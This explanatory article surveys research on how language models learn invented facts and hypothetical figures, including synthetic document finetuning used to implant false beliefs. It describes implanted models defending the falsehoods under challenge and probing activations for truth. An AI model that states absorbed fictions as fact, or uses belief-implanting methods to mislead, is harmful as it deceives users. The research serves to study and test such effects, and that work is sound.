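# How language models absorb worked examples and hypothetical figures as if they were facts

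## How a model learns from text, and what it can lose

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for each word that could come next, chooses one, adds it to the text and repeats. This process can produce an answer, an essay or a piece of code. Nearly everything the model can output about the world comes from being trained to predict a huge body of writing. A good part of that writing is invented, including textbook exercises with made-up numbers, report scenarios that start with "suppose", novels, jokes, and false claims quoted in order to deny them. People mostly remember which parts were invented, but a language model may not retain that distinction, and it can then give an invented number as the answer to an ordinary factual question.

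A school exercise is enough to show the problem:

> Suppose a bakery's ovens use 900 kWh a day. Electricity costs $0.20 per kWh. How much does the bakery pay to run its ovens for 30 days? Answer: $5,400.

The 900 in the bakery exercise is a hypothetical figure, a number made up to illustrate a method or a scenario. Whoever wrote the exercise picked it because it multiplies easily. A student who does the sum should learn how to work out an electricity bill and almost nothing about bakeries.

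### Kinds of text that do not state facts

A model can encounter the same figure in text that presents it as fact, supposition, illustration, fiction or falsehood. A claim's epistemic status is how the text presents it.

| Kind of text | How the bakery might appear | What tells a reader that it is not a plain fact |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | "Suppose a bakery's ovens use 900 kWh a day." | The word "suppose"; the layout of question and answer |
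| Hypothetical scenario | "If the ovens used 900 kWh a day, the bakery would need a bigger grid connection." | "If" and "would" |
| Fiction | "Marta's ovens ate 900 kWh a day, and the bill lay unopened on the flour bin." | The cover of the book; often nothing in the sentence |
| Satire | "Bakery's ovens now use 900 kWh a day, most of it on one croissant." | Absurdity; the reputation of the publication |
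| Reported falsehood | "A leaflet put the ovens at 900 kWh a day. The meter shows nothing of the sort." | A denial, sometimes several sentences away |

The marks appear in very different places. A novel's only label may come thousands of words before the sentence in question, and satirists omit the label on purpose. In an exercise, "Suppose" grammatically covers only the sentence it opens. Readers extend it to the next sentence by convention, but taken alone, "Electricity costs $0.20 per kWh" is a flat assertion. Exercise writers also usually choose plausible numbers, so the 900 is some evidence about real ovens, though very weak. The mistake is to repeat it as a measured or typical value.

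Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, lists belief and supposition as different attitudes that one can take to the same proposition. Someone may suppose that it is raining today in order to conclude that, if it is raining, the match will be off. They can then drop the supposition and keep the conditional. Similarly, one can correctly conclude from the bakery exercise that if ovens use 900 kWh a day and a kWh costs $0.20, thirty days cost $5,400. A model that learns from the exercise can lose the "if" and absorb the figures as facts.

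### Predicting the next token

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) explains that "learning" could be one token, but a model more commonly handles it as "learn" and "-ing". The paper uses Meta's Llama 3 as an example of scale. The model has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens of documents.

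Training goes through each document position by position. At every position the model receives the true text so far, outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and incurs a penalty that depends on one number only: the probability it gave to the token that really comes next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. Added up over a document, the penalties make the loss:

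L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and the upright bar means "given". If "900" is a single token and the model gives it a probability of 0.001 after "Suppose a bakery's ovens use", the penalty is about 6.9 (with natural logarithms). If training raises the probability to 0.5, the penalty drops to about 0.7. Training does this through gradient descent, which slightly shifts each of the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) in the direction that lowers the loss.

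This formula has no term for truth. If the model gives "900" a probability of 0.001, the loss is 6.9 whether the preceding text is "Suppose a bakery's ovens use" or "The meter shows that the bakery's ovens use". The word "suppose" can still affect the prediction of "900", because it is one of the tokens after the bar.

### Pretraining, finetuning and LoRA

Developers train a language model in three stages, according to the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). In the first and by far the largest, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in text from the web and more carefully chosen sources. One open collection, the Pile, includes books, Wikipedia and film subtitles. Another, Dolma, holds three trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code, books, encyclopedic text and social media. Developers remove duplicates and toxic language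 from such collections and filter for "quality", which often means similarity to Wikipedia and books. There is no obvious reason why such a filter would remove a clean textbook exercise or a well-written novel.

After pretraining, a model goes through instruction tuning, on examples of requests with good responses, and then preference alignment, on pairs of responses that people have ranked. Finetuning is the general term for further training an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of text. It is usually supervised, and *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) calls that form "no different from pre-training" except for the size and quality of the data.

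This sameness matters for the evidence because hardly anyone can afford to pretrain a large model repeatedly to find out what one invented claim does to it. Researchers instead finetune a finished model on documents that contain the claim, then question it. Jurafsky and Martin describe such training as continuing as if the new data came at the end of the pretraining data. Finetuning is a reasonable substitute, but it repeats the claim unusually often. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used 40,000 machine-written documents for a single false claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web documents, which is far more repetition than a stray exercise about a bakery gets.

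Many of these experiments, including the one by Slocum and colleagues, use a cheaper kind of finetuning called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W₀ fixed and adds a small correction to it:

W = W₀ + αBA

B is tall and thin, A is short and wide, and α is a scaling factor. Only A and B change during training. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 correction to it needs about 131,000. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes that LoRA often does worse than finetuning all the weights, and cites an earlier finding that it "learns less" but also forgets less of what the model already had. If a model does not absorb a claim in a LoRA experiment, it might still have done so if all the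 weights had been finetuned.

### A claim in the prompt and a claim in the weights

A model can have the bakery exercise available in two ways. A user can paste it into the prompt, the text the model is currently processing, which puts the exercise "in context". Or the exercise may have been in the training data, in which case the model no longer has the text, only whatever small changes training on it made to the weights.

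Prompting changes no weights. It changes only the activations, the temporary values that the network computes as it processes the text, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out the consequence: whatever the model picked up from one prompt is lost by the next call unless somebody supplies it again. Chalmers draws a matching line between attitudes that are active at a given moment, which in a neural network would sit in the activations, and standing ones, which would sit in the weights. (His example of a standing one is the belief that Paris is the capital of France, which a person holds even when asleep.)

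The two routes also differ in what the model can do with the information. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes experiments that gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either in the prompt or through finetuning. One test used descriptions of fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". The finetuning data put the name before the description, and the test asked for the name given the description. The model was nearly perfect with the whole dataset in the prompt, but scored near zero after finetuning because it always preferred wrong names that it had seen at the end of a training sentence. The gap was smaller in other tests, and the finetuned model managed some reversals when the facts belonged to a larger connected body of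 knowledge. Overall, the model could reverse and combine facts more easily when they were in the prompt.

However, a false claim usually persists better when a model learns it through finetuning than when a prompt supplies it. Slocum and colleagues wrote system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, to convince a model of a false claim, such as that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F). The model used the claim in its work but often abandoned it when challenged. After finetuning on documents that assumed the claim was true, the model usually maintained it when challenged, unless it was blatantly absurd.

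For the bakery exercise, the prompt is therefore the safe place, because it still contains the word "suppose" when the model answers. Models follow such signals well in context, but a disclaimer in finetuning documents often fails to stop the model from asserting their content (Penman, 2026, *Epistemic Goggles*). *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed a simplified model in which a gate chooses between a predictor that uses the prompt and one that uses the weights. On this account, if the prompt includes a question without the exercise, the model can answer only from its weights.

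### Will the number keep its "suppose"?

One can argue from the training loss that a model should learn to keep hypothetical figures separate from real ones. A model achieves the lowest loss on a body of text by reproducing how often each token follows each context. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) calls these frequencies empirical next-token distributions. Round numbers are likely after "Suppose a bakery's ovens use", while a less tidy figure like 873.4 is likely after "Last month's meter readings put the ovens at". A model that blurs exercises with measurements predicts both less well and so has a higher loss. Training therefore pushes the model to tell them apart, and it could well store something like "in this exercise, 900".

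The loss covers only contexts that occur in the training text. If somebody later asks "How much electricity do a bakery's ovens use in a day?", that context may never have occurred there, and it has no "suppose" in it, so the answer depends on how the weights generalise. Imagine two models that both predict the exercise perfectly, the first with weights that tie 900 to the exercise and the second with weights that tie 900 to bakery ovens. Their losses on the exercise are identical, so only other documents can favour the first model over the second. If the training data contain plenty of real figures for bakeries, the second model will predict those badly and training will correct it. If the exercise is nearly the only text on the subject, there is little to correct it with. This follows from the form of the loss, but only experiments can show how often it happens in practice.

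There is evidence that models reproduce content outside the context in which they learned it. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time, ranging from true statements through made-up contexts and falsehoods to scrambled words. One was a fantasy about hurricanes in which the feeling of joy is associated with the color vermilion. After training on it, the model mentioned vermilion when completing sentences about sand, human skin and polluted water, which it described as "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". The effect was strong when the model had assigned the key word a low probability in its text before training (below about one in a thousand) and slight otherwise. Three presentations of a text, spaced out among other training data, were enough to produce this relationship.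 It was much weaker when the text was placed in the prompt instead.

This differs from the bakery example. The key words were colors, places, jobs and foods, never numbers, and the models were small and are now old. A word appearing in the wrong sentence is also a cruder failure than treating 900 kWh as a fact about ovens. But it does show that gradient descent can make a word more likely well outside the text the model learned it from.

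One finding by Lampinen and colleagues points the other way. Finetuning often worked better when they split documents into single sentences and trained on each separately, though for one dataset this made plain finetuning worse. A model trained on whole documents may rely on earlier sentences to predict later ones, so that what it learns stays partly tied to those earlier sentences. If so, a model trained on whole exercises might retain some of the "suppose", and splitting them would be a bad idea because the price of $0.20 would enter training as a bare statement.

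### What "belief" means here

A model believes a claim, in the testable sense used here, if it states the claim, applies it in other tasks and keeps to it when challenged. A model that believes bakery ovens use 900 kWh a day would give that figure when asked, use it in an energy budget for a new shop without being told to, and defend it when a user objects. A model that replies "a common exercise uses 900, but real ovens vary" has learned the number without believing it.

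Slocum and colleagues use a similar standard and also test whether the model's internal activations for the claim resemble those for true claims. None of this implies that the model is conscious or has a mind. Chalmers observes that a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and aim for 70, and that describing a system in terms of "models" and "goals" avoids much of the dispute over AI minds. In a later talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he speaks of "quasi-beliefs".

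The word "belief" could still be a poor fit if a model's answers were inconsistent with one another. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* by giving each model 16 differently worded questions and decisions about each of 500 cases, drawn from medical screening, a game of hidden roles and forecasts of social science experiments. They inferred a single number, a degree of belief, from some of the responses and used it to predict others. The predictions ranked cases correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time for the most capable models, and much less often for weaker ones. The cases were described in the prompt, so the result does not directly apply to facts that a model remembers from training. It suggests that "belief" predicts the behavior of strong models well enough to be a useful term, and that a single answer of "900" from a weak model is poor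 evidence of what it believes.

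## How invented facts become knowledge a model can use

A model can give 900 kWh as an answer only if the bakery exercise has left something in its weights that an ordinary question can retrieve. Researchers study this process using made-up facts. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) used 2,048 of them in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, including the claim that Arqous is a spice extracted from celery stalks. There is no such spice, so a model that reliably connects Arqous with celery must have learned it from the experimenters' documents. With a real fact, nobody could tell how often the model had already seen it among trillions of tokens. Much of the best evidence on how language models learn facts is therefore also evidence that they learn invented ones.

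### Reciting a text and answering questions about it

*FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes verbatim from factual memorisation. In verbatim memorisation, a model given the start of a training document reproduces the rest exactly. In factual memorisation, it can express the content in other words, for instance by answering a question about something it has met only in documents. The paper also describes stylistic memorisation, where the model picks up a text's formatting and favourite phrases without its content. A model that continues "Suppose a bakery's ovens use" with "900 kWh a day" may have memorised the exercise only verbatim, which does little harm. The harm comes when the model uses that figure to answer a question about bakeries.

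A model that can recite a text perfectly may still be unable to answer questions about it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography for each. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born on October 2, 1996, studied communications and worked at Meta Platforms. They pretrained small models from scratch on the biographies, then finetuned them on questions and answers about half of the people to teach them the question format. They tested the models with questions about the other half. With one biography per person, a model could predict the first token of each detail within the biography more than 99% of the time, but it answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. It did best on birth dates, which always came straight after the name. A larger model that went through the biographies 1,350 times did no better.

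Accuracy on the questions rose to 96.6% when each person had five biographies with different wording and shuffled sentences. It reached 41% with varied wording but no shuffling, and 70% with five shuffled copies of the same sentences.

To find the cause, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on the model's internal activations at several points in a biography to predict details that came later. In models trained on one biography per person, the probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where it became almost perfect. These models had tied "Meta Platforms" to everything that preceded it in the text, such as the birth date and the university, none of which appears in a question that contains only the person's name. In models trained on five varied, shuffled biographies per person, probes could predict nearly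 all six details as soon as the name had appeared.

If the sentences always come in the same order, a model can lower its training loss equally well by linking the employer to the university or to the name. Shuffling the sentences often puts the university after the employer, so the name becomes the only cue that always comes before the employer.

This suggests that if an exercise were copied word for word everywhere, a model might link the number 900 mostly to the exercise's wording. But two other results by Allen-Zhu and Li indicate that, in a real training corpus, this would do little to stop the model from learning the number as a usable fact. When they mixed questions and answers about half of the people into pretraining, the model answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, although each person still had a single biography. When they varied the biographies of only some people,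 whom they called celebrities, accuracy rose for everyone else too. Web text contains both question-and-answer pages and varied biographies of many celebrities.

### From a name to an answer

Researchers understand fairly well how a model gets from "Anya Briar Forger" to "Meta Platforms", at least for small models and simple facts. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) summarise earlier work on the mechanism in *How do language models learn facts?* The model uses attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately.

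1. An early attention layer gathers the tokens of the name at the position of its last token.
2. Feed-forward layers act like a lookup table with the name as the key, and add what the weights hold about that person.
3. A late attention layer selects the detail that the text calls for, such as the employer, and passes it on to the prediction.

The third step lets a model answer a question even when its wording changes. "Who employs Anya Briar Forger?" and "Anya Briar Forger works for" both include her name and refer to her employer, so both can retrieve the same entry.

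Zucchet and colleagues studied how this machinery forms in a model with 44 million weights, again using invented biographies. To rule out recitation, they tested the model on sentence patterns it had not seen for the person in question. They also calculated the lowest possible loss for a model that had learned how common each birthplace or employer was but nothing about individuals. The model reached that level quickly, then stayed there for a long time before it began to learn who worked where. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. When the researchers forced a new model to use the attention patterns of a trained one, the plateau disappeared, which indicates that the retrieval route normally forms during the plateau.

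A trained language model already has a mechanism for recalling facts. To learn an invented fact that appears late in pretraining or in finetuning, it only needs to store the new association.

What the model learned about Arqous was attached to particular tokens. Gaber and colleagues trained models on English and Arabic together, writing the invented names in each language's own script so that they shared no tokens. When a model answered in one language, seeing a fact in the other language helped 0.9% as much as seeing it in the language of the answer. For a much larger model, with 7 billion weights, the figure was 5.9%. The researchers then trained a model on two copies of English that differed only in the numbers assigned to the tokens, and found no transfer between the copies.

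Retrieval also has a side effect. As soon as the model of Zucchet and colleagues began to learn facts about the people in its training data, it also gave confident wrong answers about people who were not in that data. Its confidence was lower for unfamiliar people on average, so the network does hold some trace of the difference. Suslov (2026), in *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model*, looked for such a trace in a finetuned model with 0.6 billion weights. Classifiers that used the model's internal activations could tell whether a question concerned people from the finetuning data, other people or a mixture of the two in 67 to 69% of cases. That is well above guessing but too inaccurate to be a good safeguard. Even a perfect classifier of this kind would label the bakery exercise as something the model has seen, because the exercise was in its training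 data.

### What one exposure adds, and how fast it fades

The experiments so far used artificial corpora that contained little besides biographies. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, made the first detailed measurements in conditions close to real pretraining. They had GPT-4 write 120 encyclopedia-style passages, called Fictional Knowledge, about things that do not exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars, led by a statesman named Zorgon. They then took partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model whose developers publish its training data in order. They resumed pretraining where it had stopped, but every 100 steps they replaced a little of the ordinary text with the invented passages. A step is one update of the weights, here after about 4 million tokens. A third of the passages appeared ten times in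 identical form, a third appeared ten times in different paraphrases, and a third appeared once.

At every step, the researchers measured the log probability that the model gave to the missing end of a test sentence. Each passage had 15 test sentences, of three kinds. Memorisation tests repeated a sentence from the passage, such as one saying that Mars "underwent significant political reform under Zorgon's leadership". Semantic generalisation tests reworded it, so that Mars "experienced substantial political transformation" instead. Composition tests required combining several sentences from the passage.

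After each exposure, the log probability jumped within a few dozen steps, then declined until the next exposure raised it again. The jump was largest for memorisation, smaller for reworded sentences and smallest for composition. A model with 7 billion weights gained more per exposure than one with 1 billion. A model that had already read 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than the same model at 170 billion.

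To describe the forgetting, Chang and colleagues calculate how much of the total gain is left t steps after the peak that follows the last exposure:

R(t) = (ℓₜ − ℓ_before) / (ℓ_peak − ℓ_before)

Here ℓ is the log probability of the missing words, so R is 1 at the peak and 0 when nothing remains of the gain. Plotted against the logarithm of t, R falls roughly along a straight line:

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a · log₁₀(t₂ / t₁)

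For reworded sentences and the larger model, a was between 0.20 and 0.25, meaning that a fifth to a quarter of the peak gain disappeared between steps 10 and 100. About as much disappeared again between steps 100 and 1,000, and with each further tenfold increase in steps, so forgetting was fast at first and then very slow.

If the forgetting trend continues, the gain on reworded sentences disappears after roughly 70 to 300 billion tokens. Chang and colleagues infer that if a fact appears less often than this "learnability threshold", the model forgets it completely between exposures and never learns it, however long training lasts. The idea is plausible, but the estimate is a long extrapolation from only about 6 billion tokens of measured forgetting. It also depends on how the model is trained, and dropped to between 2 and 8 billion tokens with batches one sixteenth the size.

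If the threshold is right, a model would not retain most one-off exercises. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, the bakery problem would have to appear at least 50 to 200 times, evenly spread, before what the model learned from each appearance began to accumulate. A popular textbook problem that students post on homework sites could appear that often. Even then, it is unclear when the model would start to answer "900", because Chang and colleagues measured only probabilities and never had the model write an answer.

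Gaber and colleagues tested whether models could answer questions about invented facts, and could count exposures exactly. They pretrained models with 360 million weights on ordinary web text mixed with short documents, about 20 tokens each, that mentioned the facts and were written like blog posts, advertisements or forum replies. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions that never appeared in training rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, from 34% to 96%. It climbed steeply up to about 300 exposures and was nearly flat by 1,000. In the experiments of Sun and colleagues, three exposures were enough to make "vermilion" appear in odd contexts, so a stray word evidently becomes likelier after far fewer exposures than a model needs to answer reliably.

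A large model may need fewer than 300 exposures, because bigger models gain more from each one. Under real conditions, though, 300 may be too low. The whole training run lasted 4,600 steps, so a fact with 300 exposures came up about every 15 steps, far more often than almost anything specific does on the web. Multiple choice is also a lenient test. *The Future of Facts* (2026) separates recognising a fact from recalling it and finds that the two appear at different points in training, in the same order across model families. Finally, no other text says what Arqous is. A false claim about something real has to compete with existing text, so it is harder to implant in a form that survives a challenge.

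### Copies, paraphrases and retellings

Allen-Zhu and Li seem to disagree with Chang and colleagues about paraphrase. In Allen-Zhu and Li's work, paraphrasing raised accuracy from 10% to 97%. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, identical copies produced larger immediate gains than paraphrases, even on reworded test sentences. But the model forgot the copies faster in most cases, and by the end the gains from copies and paraphrases were about equal.

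Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, offer the explanation that paraphrasing helps when batches are small and that the benefit shrinks as they grow. Chang and colleagues used very large batches, as in real pretraining.

Lee and colleagues also tested a stronger kind of variety. They took 36 real documents (computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports) that could not have been in their models' earlier training data, and used another model to rewrite each as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a question-and-answer page. They kept the total number of tokens the same in every condition, so more retellings meant fewer copies of the original. The table gives the results for a model with 7 billion weights, in the version of the experiment closest to normal pretraining. "Inference" questions require combining several statements from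 a document.

| Training text | Correct on stated facts | Correct on inference |
|---|---|---|
| None of the documents | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original only | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Original and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Original, paraphrases and retellings | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Retellings only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

The model did best when it never saw the original, even on facts that the original states outright. However, it gave the original's exact wording a lower probability than a model trained on the original did. The advantage was slight for a model with 1 billion weights and grew with model size. The gains are modest, and invented facts may behave somewhat differently, because real documents build on things a model has already learned. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) offers some theoretical support for the general pattern by deriving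 the benefit of varied text mathematically for a simplified one-layer model.

A made-up number becomes most usable to a model when people explain it, answer questions about it and write blog posts about it, as they do with interesting facts. Developers routinely remove exact duplicates from the training data, but this doesn't remove these different discussions of the same number.

Repeating the same text is a poor substitute for varying it. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) followed models through repeated passes over new documents and found that factual accuracy often peaked early and then fell, while the loss kept improving. In OLMo, accuracy reached up to 49% on the second pass and declined within a few more. Training on new facts can also make a model forget older ones. When Zucchet and colleagues finetuned their model on new people, it lost much of what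 it had learned about the old ones within a few hundred steps, before learning much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies back in only partly prevented this.

### Learning the facts or learning the style

Kirchenbauer and colleagues wanted fictions that could pass for ordinary web pages, unlike the passages about Mars, which are obviously fantasy. For FictionalQA, which they revised in 2026, they told GPT-4o to invent 100 "seed events" set on Earth and to avoid science fiction clichés. The model expanded each event into a "fictsheet", a structured list of people, places, dates and reasons, and then into 15 documents in five styles: news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate manuals and blog posts. It then wrote 7,500 questions from the 1,500 documents, such as where engineers first tested the "Ring of Silence Protocol" (at Lake Ypsilon). The researchers removed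 duplicates and any question that GPT-4o could answer without the documents, which left 3,036.

The experimenters then continued training published Llama and Gemma models, of up to 8 billion weights, on batches that were 5% fiction and 95% ordinary web text. With 50% or 100% fiction, the models memorised the documents word for word. In different runs, they held back one document per style for each event, one whole style, or every document covering a third of the events.

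Training on the documents without the questions raised multiple-choice accuracy in every model. Larger models gained more, and the best reached around 50% on questions with four options. Accuracy rose most after training on varied documents about all the events, and it made little difference whether news articles or blog posts were left out. It rose least after training on the fictsheets, although they state the facts most plainly and the models had memorised them almost perfectly. This fits what Allen-Zhu and Li found with single biographies. However, the comparison is confounded because there were only 66 fictsheets, so each was repeated in training far more often than any one document.

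The run that held back whole events from training gives the most reason for caution. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights improved by 13.4 points, from 31.9% to 45.3%, on questions about events in its training data. It improved almost as much, by 12.9 points, from 30.5% to 43.4%, on questions about events it had never encountered, so almost all of the improvement came from something other than the particular facts. Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that the models were learning "distributionally, not atomically", meaning that they picked up what answers in this kind of fiction tend to look like.

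Part of the problem is that the wrong options came from a pool of answers to other questions, and many were easy to rule out. "Western and Eastern" was an option in nearly a third of the questions, including one that asked who had discovered something. A model can learn to reject that option without learning anything about the discovery. Excluding cases where the model had merely stopped choosing this option, it still learned only slightly more of the questions about trained events (21%) than about unseen ones (19%).

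So FictionalQA by itself is weak evidence that models learn individual invented facts. The other experiments are stronger evidence. Gaber and colleagues wrote wrong options that would seem just as plausible to anyone who had not seen the fact (Arqous could come from carrot, parsley or spinach stalks), so a model could not score 96% on them from a feel for style alone. Zucchet and colleagues' model did better than the best possible guesser.

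FictionalQA adds a second way for fiction to affect a model. A model that has read thousands of exercises may have learned what numbers in exercises look like, and could then produce a round, convenient figure for a bakery that appeared in none of them. Nobody has tested whether either effect survives at full scale. Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out that their documents would make up perhaps 0.0005% of a trillion-token corpus, instead of 5%.

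## Testing whether a model treats an implanted claim as true

A model that picks "celery stalks" as the source of Arqous has learned the claim, but it may not use it in other contexts or stick to it when a user objects. Slocum and colleagues designed tests to tell whether a model does more than recall a claim, and ran them on models they had trained on falsehoods.

### Writing a world where the claim is true

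Experimenters can implant a claim through synthetic document finetuning, in which they finetune a model on many machine-written documents that all assume the claim is true. The process begins with a "universe context", a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. In one invented world, a Dr. Elena Marconi discovered in 2018 that financial traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. In that world, brain scans at Stanford explain why, and a Swiss hedge fund has used the discovery to improve its predictions by 23%. The detail makes the claim easier to believe and settles questions that a single false sentence would leave open. For example, a sentence saying that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square would leave open whether the length of the year changes too.

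A language model then lists kinds of document that could mention the claim, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It proposes specific documents of each kind, then writes and revises them. The 40,000 documents for a single claim average about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens total. Slocum and colleagues added an equal number of ordinary web pages and used LoRA to finetune Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a model with 70 billion weights already trained for chat. Unless they note otherwise, they trained a separate copy of the model on each claim.

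The training data includes web pages because finetuning on one subject makes a model bring it up where it isn't relevant. For example, a model finetuned on a false story about the drug Relyvrio mentioned the drug when asked what to consider when choosing a career in healthcare policy. Adding web pages made this rarer, and so did starting each document with a short prefix that the model saw but did not learn to predict.

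For comparison, Slocum and colleagues tried two other ways of implanting the same claims. They had Claude write 20 system prompts for each claim and kept the most convincing one. They also used AlphaEdit, which edits a model's weights directly to link a subject, such as "the optimal temperature for cake baking", to a new object, such as 450°F. AlphaEdit performed poorly throughout, often implanting one consequence of a claim and missing the rest.

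### Four classes of claim

The experiments used 24 claims, which the researchers sorted by how badly each one clashed with what the model had already learned.

| Class | Claims | Example | What the model has to overcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | 5 | President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariff plan within days | Nothing, because its training data end earlier |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights protections in August 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
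| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete absorbs methane from the air and seals its own cracks with it | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic knowledge |

The cake claim counts as egregious. Its full version also has professional bakers using frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract.

Claims about events after the training cutoff make a test that is easy to pass. The researchers chose real events that had surprised people, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and the false version was often that the event had not happened. Even without extra training, a model frequently assigned a higher probability to the false version.

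### Using the claim without a reminder

Some of the tests check whether a model applies a claim that the question does not mention. Downstream tasks require work where the claim is relevant, such as writing code for a smart oven or a web page with a cake recipe. Causal implication questions are about a consequence of the claim, such as the safety rules that a commercial bakery needs for hot equipment. Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations of an unknown quantity, put more steps between the claim and the answer. For example, a bakery's maintenance budget depends on how long its ovens last, which depends partly on how hot they run. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the true one, and the researchers discarded ambiguous cases.

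The finetuned models used their claims in all three kinds of test, though less reliably when the claim was egregious. In one prompt, a user asked whether a Master of Finance programme should require more psychology or more quantitative methods. The model with the Fibonacci claim recommended psychology, citing Marconi's research, the Stanford brain scans and the hedge fund's success. A false law of gravity even affected a model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

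Prompted models did roughly as well, and on the finance question the prompted model gave almost the same answer. A model can therefore reason competently from a claim it would give up a moment later, as people do when they work through a textbook exercise.

When Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents but generated them from a wider range of instructions, answers to direct questions hardly changed, while the models became much better at using the claim in indirect questions. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that retellings in different genres help a model most with questions that require inference.

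Models finetuned on the false claims only in English documents gave the false answer just as often when asked in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean. Gaber and colleagues had found very little transfer between English and Arabic, but they used much smaller models trained from scratch. Llama 3.3 70B had presumably learned to connect these languages before it saw the false claims.

### Keeping to the claim under pressure

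Other tests challenge the claim. One begins with a system prompt that reads "You were just finetuned on something false" and tells the model to answer from common sense and first principles. In another, the model has to find the errors in a passage that contains the claim. In a third, Claude 4 Sonnet argues against the claim over four turns of conversation.

The results for the Kansas claim were typical. In reality, 59% of voters rejected the amendment. After the warning about false finetuning, the finetuned model still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, "according to verified information". Given the same warning, a model that had the false story only in its prompt gave the correct result. In the debates, finetuned models often defended the claim with supporting details from the invented world, whereas prompted models often conceded. Pointing out facts that conflicted with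 the claim also had little effect. Finetuned models tended to reply that the matter "requires a nuanced understanding" and to accept both the claim and the conflicting facts.

Longer reasoning did not consistently reduce a model's belief in implanted claims. Slocum and colleagues implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, and asked it to examine its own knowledge critically. They varied the number of reasoning steps from 0 to 30, asked the model to imagine thinking for between five seconds and a full working day, and in some runs forced it to use an exact number of tokens. When the model considered cakes, it noted that 350°F is common advice and then settled on the implanted figure of 450°F. It changed its position during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. However, the tests stopped at 1,200 tokens, beyond which the model only repeated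 itself, so the results may not apply to the strongest reasoning models of late 2026.

Evidence in the prompt weakened belief in the false claims much more than argument did. When a simulated web search returned a full account of the true facts, the finetuned models' belief fell substantially. But a search result that supported the false version swayed a model without the finetuning by about as much. Slocum and colleagues conclude that models defer to authoritative text in context, whether it is true or false. A model that has absorbed 900 kWh from an exercise would therefore probably drop the number after looking up figures for real ovens, but something has to prompt it to look them up.

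A finetuned model might also be playing along with a claim it recognises as fiction. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs (2025)* raises this worry about synthetic document finetuning and argues that researchers cannot assume the model holds the intended belief. Slocum and colleagues tested part of this worry by telling an ordinary model to pretend that a claim was true. The model kept up the pretence well on direct questions, but its answers changed when it was told to scrutinise its reasoning. In scenarios where the false answer would cause real harm, the pretending model stated the subtle and before-cutoff claims much less often than the finetuned model, which mostly kept to them. Simple pretending therefore does not explain the results, although a model could still treat a claim as true in some contexts and false in others.

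### What probes find in the activations

A model's internal activations offer a check that does not depend on what it writes. The researchers trained truth probes, which use the activations at the end of a statement to estimate whether the statement is true:

p(true) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activation values at one layer, w and b are numbers the probe learns from examples, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The probe can only draw a flat boundary through the space of activations. If it separates true statements from false ones in examples it has not seen, the model's activations must carry information that correlates with truth.

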